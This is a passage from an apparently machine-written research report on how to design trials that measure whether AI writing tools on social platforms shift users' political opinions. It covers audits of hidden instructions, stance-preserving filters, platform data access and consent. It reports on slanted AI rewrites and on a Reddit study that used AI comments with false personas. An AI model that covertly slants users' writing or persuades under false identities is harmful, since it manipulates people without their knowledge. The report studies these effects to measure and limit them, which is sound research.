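Randomizing access shows what happens when a platform adds the tool, which is what a regulator might most want to know. But even a tool with no slant can shift average opinion. Suppose 60% of users support AI in schools and 40% oppose it. An even-handed tool makes writing easier, so people on both sides post more and become 2 points more convinced of their own view. Average support then rises by

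0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 points.

Researchers who compared people with and without the tool might attribute this rise to a slant that doesn't exist.

In the discussion groups run by Møller and colleagues, all four AI aids made comments longer. Comments averaged about 19 words in the control group and 29 in the groups with a chat assistant. Longer or more fluent posts could also affect readers, whichever side the posts take.

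Comparing two versions of the same tool that differ in slant removes most of this problem. If both versions write equally well and people use them equally often, any difference in users' opinions must come from the slant. Researchers can check writing quality beforehand by running both versions on the same drafts and comparing the length and quality of the results. Some users may abandon a version slanted against their views, but that is part of the version's effect, so the main analysis should include everyone assigned to each version.

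Comparing versions of a tool cannot show its overall effect, because everyone in the trial has the tool. Adding a third group without it would let researchers measure both that effect and the difference between versions, but would require a larger sample.

### How one line of instructions can create a slant

The simplest way to make two versions of a writing tool is to change its hidden instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues showed how small the change can be in their audit of "Explain this post", an X feature that uses the chatbot Grok to give background on someone else's post. The feature is a reading aid, but like a writing tool, it runs on instructions that users don't normally see. X has published these instructions, which include four guidelines on what makes a good answer.

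The researchers gave Grok the published instructions and 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. In each of five runs, Grok produced three one-sentence claims about each post, for a total of 1,170 claims. Another AI model then classified each claim as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.

For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims supported the post's position and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated measurements, Grok was an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

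They then removed each guideline in turn. One guideline instructed Grok to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for boldly unconcerned with what others think). Including it increased the gap by 20 points, and without it the remaining gap was not statistically detectable. The guideline does not mention abortion, so a company could introduce a slant on an issue without considering that issue.

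The audit used xAI's programming interface instead of the live feature, and the posts dated from 2016. It also covered only one topic and did not measure readers' opinions. But it suggests a trial in which two groups use the same model, one with a particular guideline and one without it. Researchers would have to test the versions first, because one of the other guidelines made Grok's claims more neutral and another made them less neutral. They could otherwise mistake the effect of such a change for the effect of a slant.

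### Changing the model, the interface or the filter

Switching models is a less precise treatment. Two models may differ in speed, style and the length of their output, so a difference in users' opinions could have several causes. The comparison might also show no difference because both models lean the same way, as many models in the editing audit did. It would mainly help a company choosing between two suppliers.

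An experiment could give one group a clean rewrite and another the same rewrite with every change marked, to test whether seeing the changes reduces the tool's influence on users. It could also vary which suggestions the tool offers. Møller and colleagues' reply tool offered agreeing, neutral and disagreeing suggestions, and participants chose the agreeing ones 49% of the time and the disagreeing ones 21%. They might have agreed just as often without help, but a tool that offered only agreeing replies would make disagreeing more work.

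A stance-preserving filter compares the tool's text with the user's draft and rejects versions that change the user's position. It would be a natural treatment for a company that is unwilling to add a slant on purpose, but making one that works is difficult. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) told nine models to argue for one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", on 112 debate topics. Each model then judged the position of its own arguments without seeing the original instructions. The best model recovered the intended position 69% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

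Mild opinions had the lowest recovery rates. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recovered "agree" in only 15% of cases and "disagree" in 14%, but it almost always recovered the two strong positions. Telling it to check its own work and giving it more computation for reasoning raised its overall score from 59% to 78%. The models drafted arguments rather than editing a user's text, so the figures may not apply to a rewriting button. Liu and colleagues also found signs that some errors arose when the model read the argument. This matters for a filter, which also has to judge positions.

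Instructions to preserve the writer's style are not fully reliable. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that, with such instructions, models almost stopped cutting descriptions of events from personal stories but still removed words that link causes to effects.

A partial filter also means a trial needs more people. If the filter removes half of the slant, and opinion shifts in proportion to slant, the difference between the groups is half as large and the trial needs four times as many people. Before recruiting anyone, researchers should therefore measure how much slant the filter leaves. They should also measure slant separately from extremity, because a filter could reduce one and not the other.

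### From the effect of an offer to the effect of use

Many people who are offered a writing tool never use it, but researchers running an access experiment can still estimate the effect on some of those who do. Random assignment gives the treatment and control groups the same mix of three kinds of people, on average. Compliers use the tool only if the platform offers it. Others use it even if they are assigned to the control group, and the rest never use it.

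If the offer changes nothing for people who would use the tool anyway or never use it, the whole difference between the groups comes from compliers:

intention-to-treat effect = share of compliers × effect on compliers

Researchers cannot identify individual compliers, but they can work out how many there are. Users in the treatment group include compliers and people who would use the tool anyway, whereas users in the control group include only the latter. Subtracting one share from the other leaves the compliers, so

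complier effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share using the tool in the treatment group − share using it in the control group).

This assumes that nobody uses the tool only when the platform *doesn't* offer it, which seems safe. Suppose 35% of the treatment group use the tool, 5% of the control group get it through a second account, and the offer shifts average opinion by 0.03 SD. The complier effect is 0.03 ÷ 0.30 = 0.10 SD.

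Low take-up increases the sample a trial needs, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the average effect. If the tool shifts its users by 0.2 SD and everyone in the treatment group uses it, a trial without a baseline survey needs about 390 people per group. If only 20% use it, and nobody in the control group does, the average effect falls to a fifth of that, or 0.04 SD. The trial then needs 5² = 25 times as many people, or about 9,800 per group. Dividing the result by 0.2 afterwards also multiplies the margin of error by five, so it does not restore the lost precision.

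Randomly encouraging people to use the tool is usually an even weaker design. Suppose everyone already has the tool, and a prompt raises the share who use it from 20% to 26%. Only 6% of people are compliers, meaning they use the tool because of the prompt, and detecting the same effect on them takes about 109,000 people per group. The result would also describe only these compliers, who may differ from people who use the tool without a prompt. Encouragement is therefore best kept for when the platform refuses to withhold the tool from anyone.

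Comparing two versions of a rewriting button reduces the sample needed when few people use it. Users can't tell which version they have until they press the button, so the version can't influence who presses it for the first time. Researchers can therefore limit the analysis to people who pressed it at least once and still have comparable groups. If the versions' effects on users differ by 0.2 SD, the analysis needs about 390 such people per group. With 20% take-up, researchers would have to recruit about 1,960 per group, five times as many as with full take-up. An access experiment would need 25 times as many, because its control group has no button to press and the analysis can't be limited in the same way.

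### When the offer changes people who never accept a suggestion

The complier formula can fail badly with inline completion, because people who accept none of the suggested words may still shift their views. Suppose everyone in the treatment group sees suggestions. The 40% who accept some of them shift by 0.2 SD, and the other 60% shift by 0.1 SD just from reading them. The average effect is

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14 SD.

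Dividing the average effect of 0.14 SD by the 40% who accepted a suggestion gives 0.35 SD, well above the true effect on either group. If researchers count everyone who saw a suggestion as a user, they get the correct average of 0.14 SD.

Even a rewriting button could affect people who never press it, because knowing that the tool exists could change how they read other people's posts. In Møller and colleagues' control group, participants estimated that about 14% of the others were using AI, compared with 38% to 44% in the groups with AI aids. A user who suspects that a post is AI-written may take its argument less seriously. If researchers expect such effects, they should report the effect of offering the tool and not try to convert it into an effect of using it.

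### Control users with a chatbot in another tab

Withholding an embedded tool does not stop people from writing with AI. In the last full week before Australians got Change.org's own tool, the classifier built by Corpus and colleagues flagged 67.9% of petitions as AI-written in countries that had the tool and 27.7% in Australia. Some of the flagged Australian petitions may be false positives, but people probably wrote many of them with outside chatbots.

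Ignoring AI use in the control group would understate the complier effect. If a similar trial found that the offer shifted opinion by 0.04 SD, dividing by the rate of AI use in the group offered it (0.679) would give 0.06 SD, while dividing by the difference in use between the two groups (0.402) would give 0.10 SD.

The second calculation assumes that the offer makes no difference to people who would have used AI anyway, but some of them will switch from an outside chatbot to the embedded tool, which may have a different slant. It is safer to count only use of the embedded tool and accept that the result compares it with whatever people would otherwise have done. Suppose 70% of its users would have written unaided and 30% would have used a chatbot with the same slant. If writing with either one shifts people by 0.2 SD compared with writing unaided, the estimated effect will be 0.14 SD. This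 is the right estimate for a platform deciding whether to add a tool, but it understates the influence of AI writing as a whole.

Outside chatbots are less of a problem when researchers compare two versions of the tool. People who paste in text from elsewhere and never use the tool receive neither version, so they reduce the number of people exposed without changing what the comparison means. Surveying both groups about chatbot use would show how common this is.

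### Change.org's staggered release

The nearest real-world precedent is the release of Change.org's drafting tool. People in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access on 2 October 2023, and Australians got it in late December. Corpus and colleagues collected 1.5 million petitions posted from 2022 to 2024 and compared the countries over the eleven weeks up to 15 December.

The researchers used difference-in-differences. If petitions grow by 60 words in the countries with the tool and by 6 words in Australia over the same period, the estimated effect is 54 words. Subtracting Australia's change removes any trend that all the countries share, such as the growing use of ChatGPT. The method relies on the assumption that, without the tool, petitions would have changed by the same amount everywhere. The researchers found that trends had been parallel before the release, which supports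 the assumption but can't prove it.

The main comparison used 279,131 English-language petitions from the eleven weeks and from a 65-week period before anyone had the tool. It left out the six months in between, when Change.org was testing the tool on some users, because the researchers did not know who had access. During those months, the style of petitions sometimes changed sharply as the company tried different hidden instructions.

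The tool had a large effect on the text. The median petition grew by 54 words, from 110, and its reading level rose by one and a half school grades. The average similarity between petitions increased by 23%. Plain verbs such as "stop" and "let" had been the most common in titles, but "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent.

Petitions did no better as a result. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.4 to 1.3. This does not establish that the tool did harm, but it makes an improvement of more than about one point unlikely. The share that reached ten signatures did not improve either, and the number of people writing petitions did not detectably change.

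Corpus and colleagues suggest three reasons why better-written petitions attracted no more support. The tool may have improved the style without adding the local knowledge that persuades people, readers may have suspected that AI was involved, or writers may have felt less attached to their petitions and shared them less. The data cannot separate these explanations.

They also followed 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who gained access to the tool between petitions, second petitions were 39% longer than first ones and had 25% lower odds of receiving a comment. The researchers reasonably treat this as further evidence that the tool did not help, but it is weak evidence of harm because the odds also fell in the other groups. They fell by 34% among people who had the tool both times and by about 18% among those who never had it, though the latter change could be due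 to chance.

The study had only one main control country, so anything unusual in Australia that autumn could look like an effect of the tool. The results for text are still convincing because they were large, appeared in all three countries and held up when the researchers added New Zealand and India as controls.

A similar comparison would be much less convincing for public opinion. Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, twelve days into the eleven weeks, and an event like that could easily shift political attitudes more than a writing tool would. Corpus and colleagues did not survey anyone's opinions, and the outcomes they measured are poor substitutes for a survey. People mostly sign petitions they already agree with, often because a friend sent them the link. Writers also choose their own cause, so the tool produces arguments for whatever they request. Petitions that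 sound more alike could still make opposite demands, so the increase in similarity is not evidence of a slant.

A platform could learn much more from a staggered release by dividing its users into many regions or clusters, randomizing the order in which they get the tool, and surveying people before and during the release. The comparison would end when the last group got the tool, so the platform would have to space the releases far enough apart for opinions to change.

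### LinkedIn's withdrawal of its rewriting tool

LinkedIn instead removed a tool that members had used for more than two years. It announced the decision on 30 July 2026, although Hutchinson dates the removal itself to August (*LinkedIn ditches post enhancement, launches Post Proofreader*, 2026). If the tool had been slanting posts, removing it might have visibly changed what members wrote.

The withdrawal is a poor natural experiment because LinkedIn changed several other things at about the same time. It added a button for reporting posts that seem like "AI slop", and Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool* says that reported posts reach fewer people. It also expanded its identity checks and improved its bot detection, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reports that members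 used the new button more than a million times in two weeks and that views of posts LinkedIn classed as slop fell by 40%. These measures could have caused any change in what members read or believed that August.

Comparing LinkedIn members who had often used the tool with members who never had might not isolate the effect of removing it. Frequent users probably also had more of their posts reported, so they would have lost part of their audience as well as the tool. Many could have switched to an outside chatbot, and by September paying members also had a replacement, Post Proofreader, which marks its suggested changes for the user to review. Comparing paying members with the rest would not help much, since the two groups are likely to differ in other ways.

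Even a clean comparison would mostly provide evidence about text. LinkedIn is not known to have surveyed members' political opinions before the withdrawal, its chief executive had said that few people used the tool, and removing a tool may not reverse opinion changes it has already caused. The company could have solved the most basic problem, the lack of a control group, by keeping the old button for a random 1% of its 1.3 billion registered members for a few months. Those roughly 13 million people would have been subject to the same new rules on slop as everyone else.

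## Data access, independence and consent

Only the company that runs a writing tool can randomly assign it to millions of users and record what they do with it. Outside researchers must persuade the company to work with them, recruit volunteers and alter the tool in the volunteers' browsers, or use a law that makes the company share its data. These arrangements differ in who controls each stage of a study.

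| Arrangement | Who assigns users | Who holds the logs | Who analyses them | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-internal test | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| Company–academic partnership, as with Meta | Company, following a design agreed with academics | Company | Company employees, using methods the academics choose | Academics, after a company check for confidential or personal information |
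| Independent study | Researchers | Researchers, for volunteers only | Researchers | Researchers |
| Access required by law | Company, in tests it has already run | Company, which must share what a regulator requests | Researchers | Researchers, who must make their results free to read |

Companies can run very large internal tests, and they usually treat acceptance of their terms of service as consent. But these tests tend to measure activity, such as posts and time spent, rather than opinions. Companies can also withhold unwelcome results, and may prefer not to look for a political slant that they would then have to explain.

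Independent studies give researchers the most control but far fewer participants, and browser extensions miss whatever people do on their phones.

### How independent the Meta partnership was

Facebook (2020), as Meta was then called, published the terms of its election project in advance. The company would not pay the 17 academics. It could review their papers and remove confidential or personal information, but could not reject a paper. NORC, a research institution at the University of Chicago, was the survey partner, and its ethics board approved the study. NORC also arranged for data to be matched with voting records, so Facebook never held those records.

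Facebook invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the project and report on it. He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He judged the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking", but does not consider the project a model for others. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he said the academics had "independence by permission". Iyer quotes him as writing that "Meta set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' overall independence.

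Outside researchers often become temporary employees of a platform, which pays them and lets them see raw data. As a precaution, the academics who worked with Meta refused such payment, so they could not see individual users' raw data. Meta employees ran the analyses instead, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*. The academics checked the code and sometimes watched over a shared screen as Meta researchers tried different analyses.

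Meta also restricted what the academics could test. Some wanted to invent features that might reduce polarization or help people recognize true information, but Meta would not allow it. The company could also refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds.

The order of the papers is harder to judge. Wagner told Hendrix that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to have the smallest effects and recommended finishing them first. The first headlines therefore reported that changing Facebook had little effect. But these experiments were also the quickest to analyse, and the academics agreed to the order.

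Outside researchers can fail to learn what data is available. The lead researchers on one paper asked Meta for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused to provide it for individuals. After a journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have had network data, because another team on the project was using a different kind from the one they had requested. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had withheld information or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

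There is still a good case for partnership. Wagner believes that without it the academics could not have changed people's feeds, surveyed so many people so often and linked the answers to other data. He also saw Meta's researchers readily offer advice on methods. When Meta's public relations staff wanted to release Nick Clegg's statement about the results before the papers came out, the two lead academics objected and Meta waited.

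Hidden information would be a bigger problem in a study of a writing tool, because one line of instructions can create a slant and outsiders may not know that the line exists. A contract should require the company to disclose every instruction, filter and model version, and to let academics run their own code on the raw logs inside a secure system. It should also fix the order of publication before anyone sees results. Wagner recommends that such research not rely entirely on the company for funding. An outside funder could at least pay for the opinion surveys, which the company does not need to control.

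### What European law lets researchers request

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from very large online platforms and search engines, which are services the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(12) covers data publicly visible on the platform. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, as Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. A study of a writing tool would need access under Article 40(4), because the public can see finished posts but not drafts or records of who had the tool.

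*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) sets out the procedure for access to non-public data. Applicants must belong to a university or another body that does research on a non-profit or public-interest basis. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to make their results available free of charge. They do not have to be based in the EU.

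The research must concern a systemic risk in the EU or a measure meant to reduce one. Such risks include negative effects on public debate and elections, so research on a slanted writing tool on a social network would probably qualify. Applicants must explain why they need each kind of data and how they will protect it.

Researchers apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform is established. The platform's regulator decides, and for most of these platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. It has 80 working days to reject the application or send the platform a formal request, and can take longer if it gives reasons. It also decides whether researchers receive the data directly or work on it in a secure system.

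The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator has another 15 days to respond. A platform that still disagrees can request mediation within five working days. The two sides then have up to 20 working days to appoint a mediator and begin mediation, and up to 40 more to reach an agreement. The platform pays for the mediation, and the regulator does not have to take part. If every step takes the maximum time, the procedure lasts nearly eight months, not counting extensions or court cases.

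### Existing experiments but not new ones

Article 40 covers data that a platform already holds, and the platform can object to a request for data that does not exist. The law does not oblige a platform to run an experiment, so researchers could not use it to make LinkedIn give half of its members a less slanted tool.

Researchers can ask for records of experiments a company has already run. The European Commission's rules mention tests of new features, "including the results of A/B tests", which are randomized comparisons of two versions. The rules also mention people's connections, the content they saw and logs of changes to content moderation systems.

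Such records could help researchers study writing tools by showing, for example, who had access to Change.org's drafting tool during its test period, which Corpus and colleagues did not know. Change.org is not a designated platform, but LinkedIn is. If LinkedIn randomized the release of its rewriting tool and kept the records, researchers could use them to estimate the tool's effect on posts, but without survey answers they could not measure its effect on writers' opinions. LinkedIn has withdrawn the tool, and Article 40 does not oblige it to keep the old records for future applicants.

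The law does not define "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms take advantage of this and tend to interpret the word as predefined, anonymous totals. A table of average post lengths would be little use to a researcher comparing drafts with finished posts, so applicants should describe exactly what they need.

Article 40 mostly doesn't cover email and office software. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public, and it treats email and private messages as private communication. Researchers therefore cannot use Article 40 to request data on Gmail's Help Me Write or on writing suggestions in Word. A rewriting button for public LinkedIn posts is covered because it is part of a designated platform. The law distinguishes between WhatsApp's public channels and its private chats.

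The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine on 31 August 2026, along with Reddit and Roblox as platforms, according to Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. All three must comply by January 2027, as Slaughter and May note in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). It is uncertain whether researchers can use ChatGPT's designation to study how it rewrites people's texts, since rewriting has little to do with search.

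### Requests and enforcement in late 2026

The procedure for requesting access to non-public data opened at the end of October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes from a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

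The application process is demanding. On the day the portal opened, Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague applied for TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven points. One was their status as university researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the authority making the decision. In *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026), they advise others to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officers from the start.

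Enforcement has so far concerned public data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling report that X accepted only 4.7% of applications in one month of 2024. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the problems. X agreed to provide free access, review applications faster and stop banning eligible researchers from scraping public data. CDE Almería's *La Comisión acepta el plan de acción de X* reports that the board of national regulators had considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures.

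Meta made legally binding commitments in November 2026, but the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (2026) describes only changes to how users report content and make complaints. Article 40(4) of the DSA may become useful for studying writing tools, but a team planning a trial now should not depend on it.

### What the AI Act adds

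The EU's AI Act covers AI tools in email and office software as well as on social platforms. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

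An ordinary tool with a slight, unintended slant would probably not meet these conditions. A shift of 0.02 SD in average opinion might matter politically, but it would be hard to show that any one person had made a harmful decision because of it. A company that secretly slanted its suggestions before a referendum would meet the conditions much more clearly.

The act also regulates general-purpose models, which include the language models behind most writing tools. Providers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the EU's voluntary code of practice lists harmful manipulation among them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, appointing independent experts to do so, and fining providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These experts could measure how a model changes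 standard drafts, but the act doesn't give outside researchers a general right to usage data or require trials on users. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that existing EU law may be insufficient for the risks they describe.

### Two experiments on people who had not been told

In January 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to find out whether emotions spread between people. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the study. Facebook left out some posts containing positive words for some users, and some posts containing negative words for others. People who saw fewer positive posts used about 0.1% fewer positive words in their own posts. The researchers measured only what people wrote, so the result does not establish how they felt.

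The paper stated that users gave informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern that the study may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out. Cornell University, where two of the authors had worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the experiment because Facebook carried it out for its own purposes. The partnership therefore let the study avoid the review a university experiment would normally need.

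The second case involved persuasion by AI. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Some accounts used false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another model first inferred details such as the original poster's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

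The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only afterwards. They argued that the question was important and that telling people about the AI comments would have spoiled the experiment. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using existing posts from the same forum, without experimenting on its members. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later issued a formal warning, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

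Facebook showed people real posts from their friends, whereas the Zurich researchers invented personal histories. A trial of a writing tool would resemble the Zurich study in trying to measure influence on people's political opinions, but it would not need false identities.

### Whether a trial can keep the slant secret

US rules for federally funded research allow an ethics board to waive consent only if the study involves no more than minimal risk, would be impracticable without the waiver, and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers should also inform participants afterwards where appropriate. These rules usually don't cover companies' own product tests but are a reasonable standard for any trial.

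A secret slant would be hard to justify under the second condition, because laboratory evidence suggests that secrecy may not be necessary. In the autocomplete experiments, warning people about the bias beforehand did not detectably reduce its effect. Researchers could therefore tell participants that they will receive one of several versions of a writing tool, which may favour different opinions, without naming the issues. Some people might guess the purpose or answer differently because of the notice. But both groups would receive the same notice, so it should not create a difference between them by itself.

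Debriefing may not undo the tool's effect on participants' opinions. In the same experiments, a short message after the writing task did not detectably reverse it. Researchers might do better by showing participants their original drafts next to the tool's versions, presenting arguments for the other side, and offering to correct or delete posts. Until researchers have tested such a debriefing, an ethics board should assume that some participants will keep the opinions the tool gave them.

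Participants should be able to withdraw their data after the debriefing. This could bias the results if withdrawals are more common in the group that used the slanted tool. To reduce this risk, researchers could describe both versions of the tool to everyone and ask whether they want to withdraw before revealing which version each person used. People could still withdraw later, and the researchers would report how many did in each group.

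The ethical problem is much smaller if the trial removes a slant instead of adding one. One group could keep the company's current tool while the other received a version with a stance-preserving filter. Nobody would then face more influence than they would without the trial. Nyhan and colleagues followed similar reasoning when they reduced, but never increased, exposure to like-minded posts. However, an ordinary tool may have only a weak slant, so the trial would need more participants.

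Deliberately adding a slant could also make a trial more likely to fall under the AI Act's ban, which covers purposeful manipulation. The act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, but a company's modified commercial tool might not qualify. A separate exemption for testing before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

### Readers who never agreed

Asking only writers for consent leaves out the people who read their posts. If 10,000 users each publish one slanted post to 200 readers, the trial could reach 2 million people who never joined it. Requiring consent also makes it hard to run a trial on whole clusters. Only 1.3% of the Facebook users who saw one of the 2020 invitations consented. At that rate, a cluster of 5,000 would have 65 participants, and giving the tool only to them would hardly change what anyone in the cluster reads.

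One argument for going ahead is that the posts are ordinary speech. The writer chose to publish them, and people constantly read posts that other people or AI tools have edited. The risk to each reader is also small, since Röttger and colleagues found that an AI-assisted paragraph was only slightly more persuasive than a human one. If the company releases the tool without a trial, even more people will read the posts and nobody will learn what effect they have.

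*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) found that people often consider it less appropriate to randomize people between two policies than to impose either policy on everyone. An ethics board should not assume that an untested rollout is safer just because it is not called an experiment.

The main argument against running the trial without readers' consent is that a small effect on each reader could add up to a large effect on public opinion, which is what the trial is meant to investigate. If researchers call the question urgent because the influence might be large, they cannot also assure readers that it is negligible. Readers also cannot leave a study they do not know about, and debriefing everyone who saw a post would be difficult. Facebook said its study was too small to affect the election because the participants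 were about 0.1% of eligible voters, but a cluster trial could reach a much larger share of the voters in a particular place.

The Ottawa Statement (2012), a set of ethical guidelines for cluster trials, counts people as research participants if they are the intended recipients of a treatment, if researchers deliberately change their environment, or if researchers collect data from them or obtain identifiable private information about them. Someone who happens to see an edited post in a study of writers would probably not count as a participant, but would if researchers had designed the trial to change what that person's community reads.

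In a study of the reader effect, the platform could hide AI-edited posts from half of a group of consenting readers, so nobody outside the group would see anything different. A cluster trial cannot obtain everyone's consent, so it would be defensible only if the company could reasonably release either version of the tool anyway and neither had an added slant. The company should also announce the trial publicly, let people opt out of the tool, and avoid the weeks before an election.

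### Measuring drafts without reading them

A trial needs to compare what users typed with what the tool produced, but drafts can contain secrets that people decided not to share. Emails also include information about other people, who have not agreed to be part of the trial.

Facebook has studied unpublished writing without collecting the text. In *Self-Censorship on Facebook* (2013), Das and Kramer examined posts and comments that 3.9 million users began but did not publish. The software recorded only whether someone had typed at least five characters. Over 17 days, 71% of the users abandoned at least one post or comment. Even this limited record may surprise people who think deleted drafts are not tracked, so a trial that keeps one should say so in its consent form.

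Measuring slant requires more information, but researchers still do not need to see the text. Software on the user's device, or in a secure part of the company's system, could score the user's draft and the AI-edited text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). It would save only the issue, the two scores and the version of the tool, then discard any extra copy of the text. If the draft scores 0.50 and the edited text scores 0.53, the recorded shift is 0.03.

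These scores are still sensitive because a score on abortion estimates a person's political opinion, even without the original words, and EU data protection law gives such opinions special protection. Researchers should therefore publish only averages. They can also add a small random number to each average, a method called *differential privacy*, so that nobody can work out an individual's score.

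Suppose *n* users each contribute one average shift, which must lie between −1 and 1. Changing one person's data can move the group average by at most 2/*n*. A common version of the method adds noise with a standard deviation of

√2 × 2 ÷ (*n* × ε)

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the privacy protection, and smaller values protect more. At ε = 1, changing one person's data can alter the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 2.7. With 10,000 users, the noise is about 0.0003, which would hardly affect an estimated shift of 0.03. With 50 users, it is about 0.057, nearly twice the shift. Researchers can therefore protect privacy with little loss of accuracy when they report on large groups, but not when they report on small communities or rare issues. Each additional published average also weakens the protection, so researchers should decide in advance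 which ones they need.

Someone still has to check that the scoring software is accurate on real drafts. A few hundred volunteers could donate theirs after removing names and other people's messages, and human raters could compare their judgements with the software's scores. Volunteers may write about less private matters than other users do, so the software could be less accurate on other users' drafts. For encrypted services such as WhatsApp, scoring on the user's device may be the only practical option, because the company should not be able to read the messages.

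## One experiment worked through in numbers

Suppose a large American social network plans to add an "improve" button to its text box in 2027, a year without a presidential or congressional election. The company has two versions and agrees to test both before choosing one. A pilot would have to check many of the numbers in this example. Testing a new button avoids the problem that users of an established tool may already have shifted their views.

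### Two versions of the button

The unfiltered version uses the company's language model as it is. The filtered version uses the same model but generates several rewrites and picks the one whose position is closest to that of the user's draft. Nobody has added a slant to either version, and the company could reasonably release either one, so randomizing whole communities is defensible.

Röttger and colleagues built a similar filter, which more than halved the extremity that AI added to people's opinions. AI also made writers seem more confident, clear and knowledgeable, and the filter reduced the gains in confidence and clarity by about 27% and the gain in apparent knowledge by 17%. The two versions of the button would therefore differ in tone as well as slant. To separate the effects of tone and slant, the company applies the filter to issues on which the model has a slant and to comparison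 issues on which it has none. If a more confident tone shifts opinion by itself, the shift should appear on both kinds of issue.

The company filters only drafts about twelve chosen issues. On every other subject, the two versions are identical.

To choose the issues, researchers audit both versions before the launch. They could follow Tsirtsis and colleagues, who took up to 200 human posts per topic, split evenly between the two sides, and requested rewrites of each post with three differently worded prompts, using each prompt five times. With 200 posts, that makes 3,000 rewrites per issue for each version, or 72,000 for twelve issues across both versions. If the unfiltered version moves posts about gun control by 0.05 towards support and the filtered version moves them by 0.01, the slant gap is 0.04. The researchers pick four issues with a large gap, four with about half that gap, and four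 with no slant in either version.

The last four may take a long time to find. Gemma 3, the model that Tsirtsis and colleagues examined most closely, had a detectable slant on all six topics in their main analysis.

The researchers then register their hypothesis that users' opinions will move towards the unfiltered version's side. They expect opinions to move about twice as far on the issues with a large gap as on those with half that gap, and not at all on the comparison issues.

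### Who gets which version

The company divides its users into 400 clusters of connected people. In 200 control clusters, everyone gets the filtered version. In the other 200, a random 80% of users get the unfiltered version and the rest get the filtered one. In each cluster, 100 people complete the final survey, 40,000 in total.

The 80% has to apply to everyone in a cluster, not just the people who take the survey. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier field experiment in which researchers sampled every fourth household in a neighbourhood and offered the treatment to 80% of those. Only 20% of the neighbourhood received the offer, so the experiment tested much weaker spillovers than the 80% rate suggested.

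The clusters must also be large. About 0.5% of the Facebook users whom Meta invited in 2020 completed the baseline survey, and about 83% of the participants in the like-minded sources experiment answered a survey after the election. At those rates, getting 100 final answers per cluster requires about 121 baseline surveys and 24,000 users in each cluster, or nearly 10 million users altogether. Clusters of 5,000, the average size on Kuaishou, would supply only about 20 final answers each. Recruitment may be easier on some platforms. In the deactivation experiment by Allcott and colleagues, 2% of invited Instagram users agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate, four times the share on Facebook.

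The design allows three comparisons:

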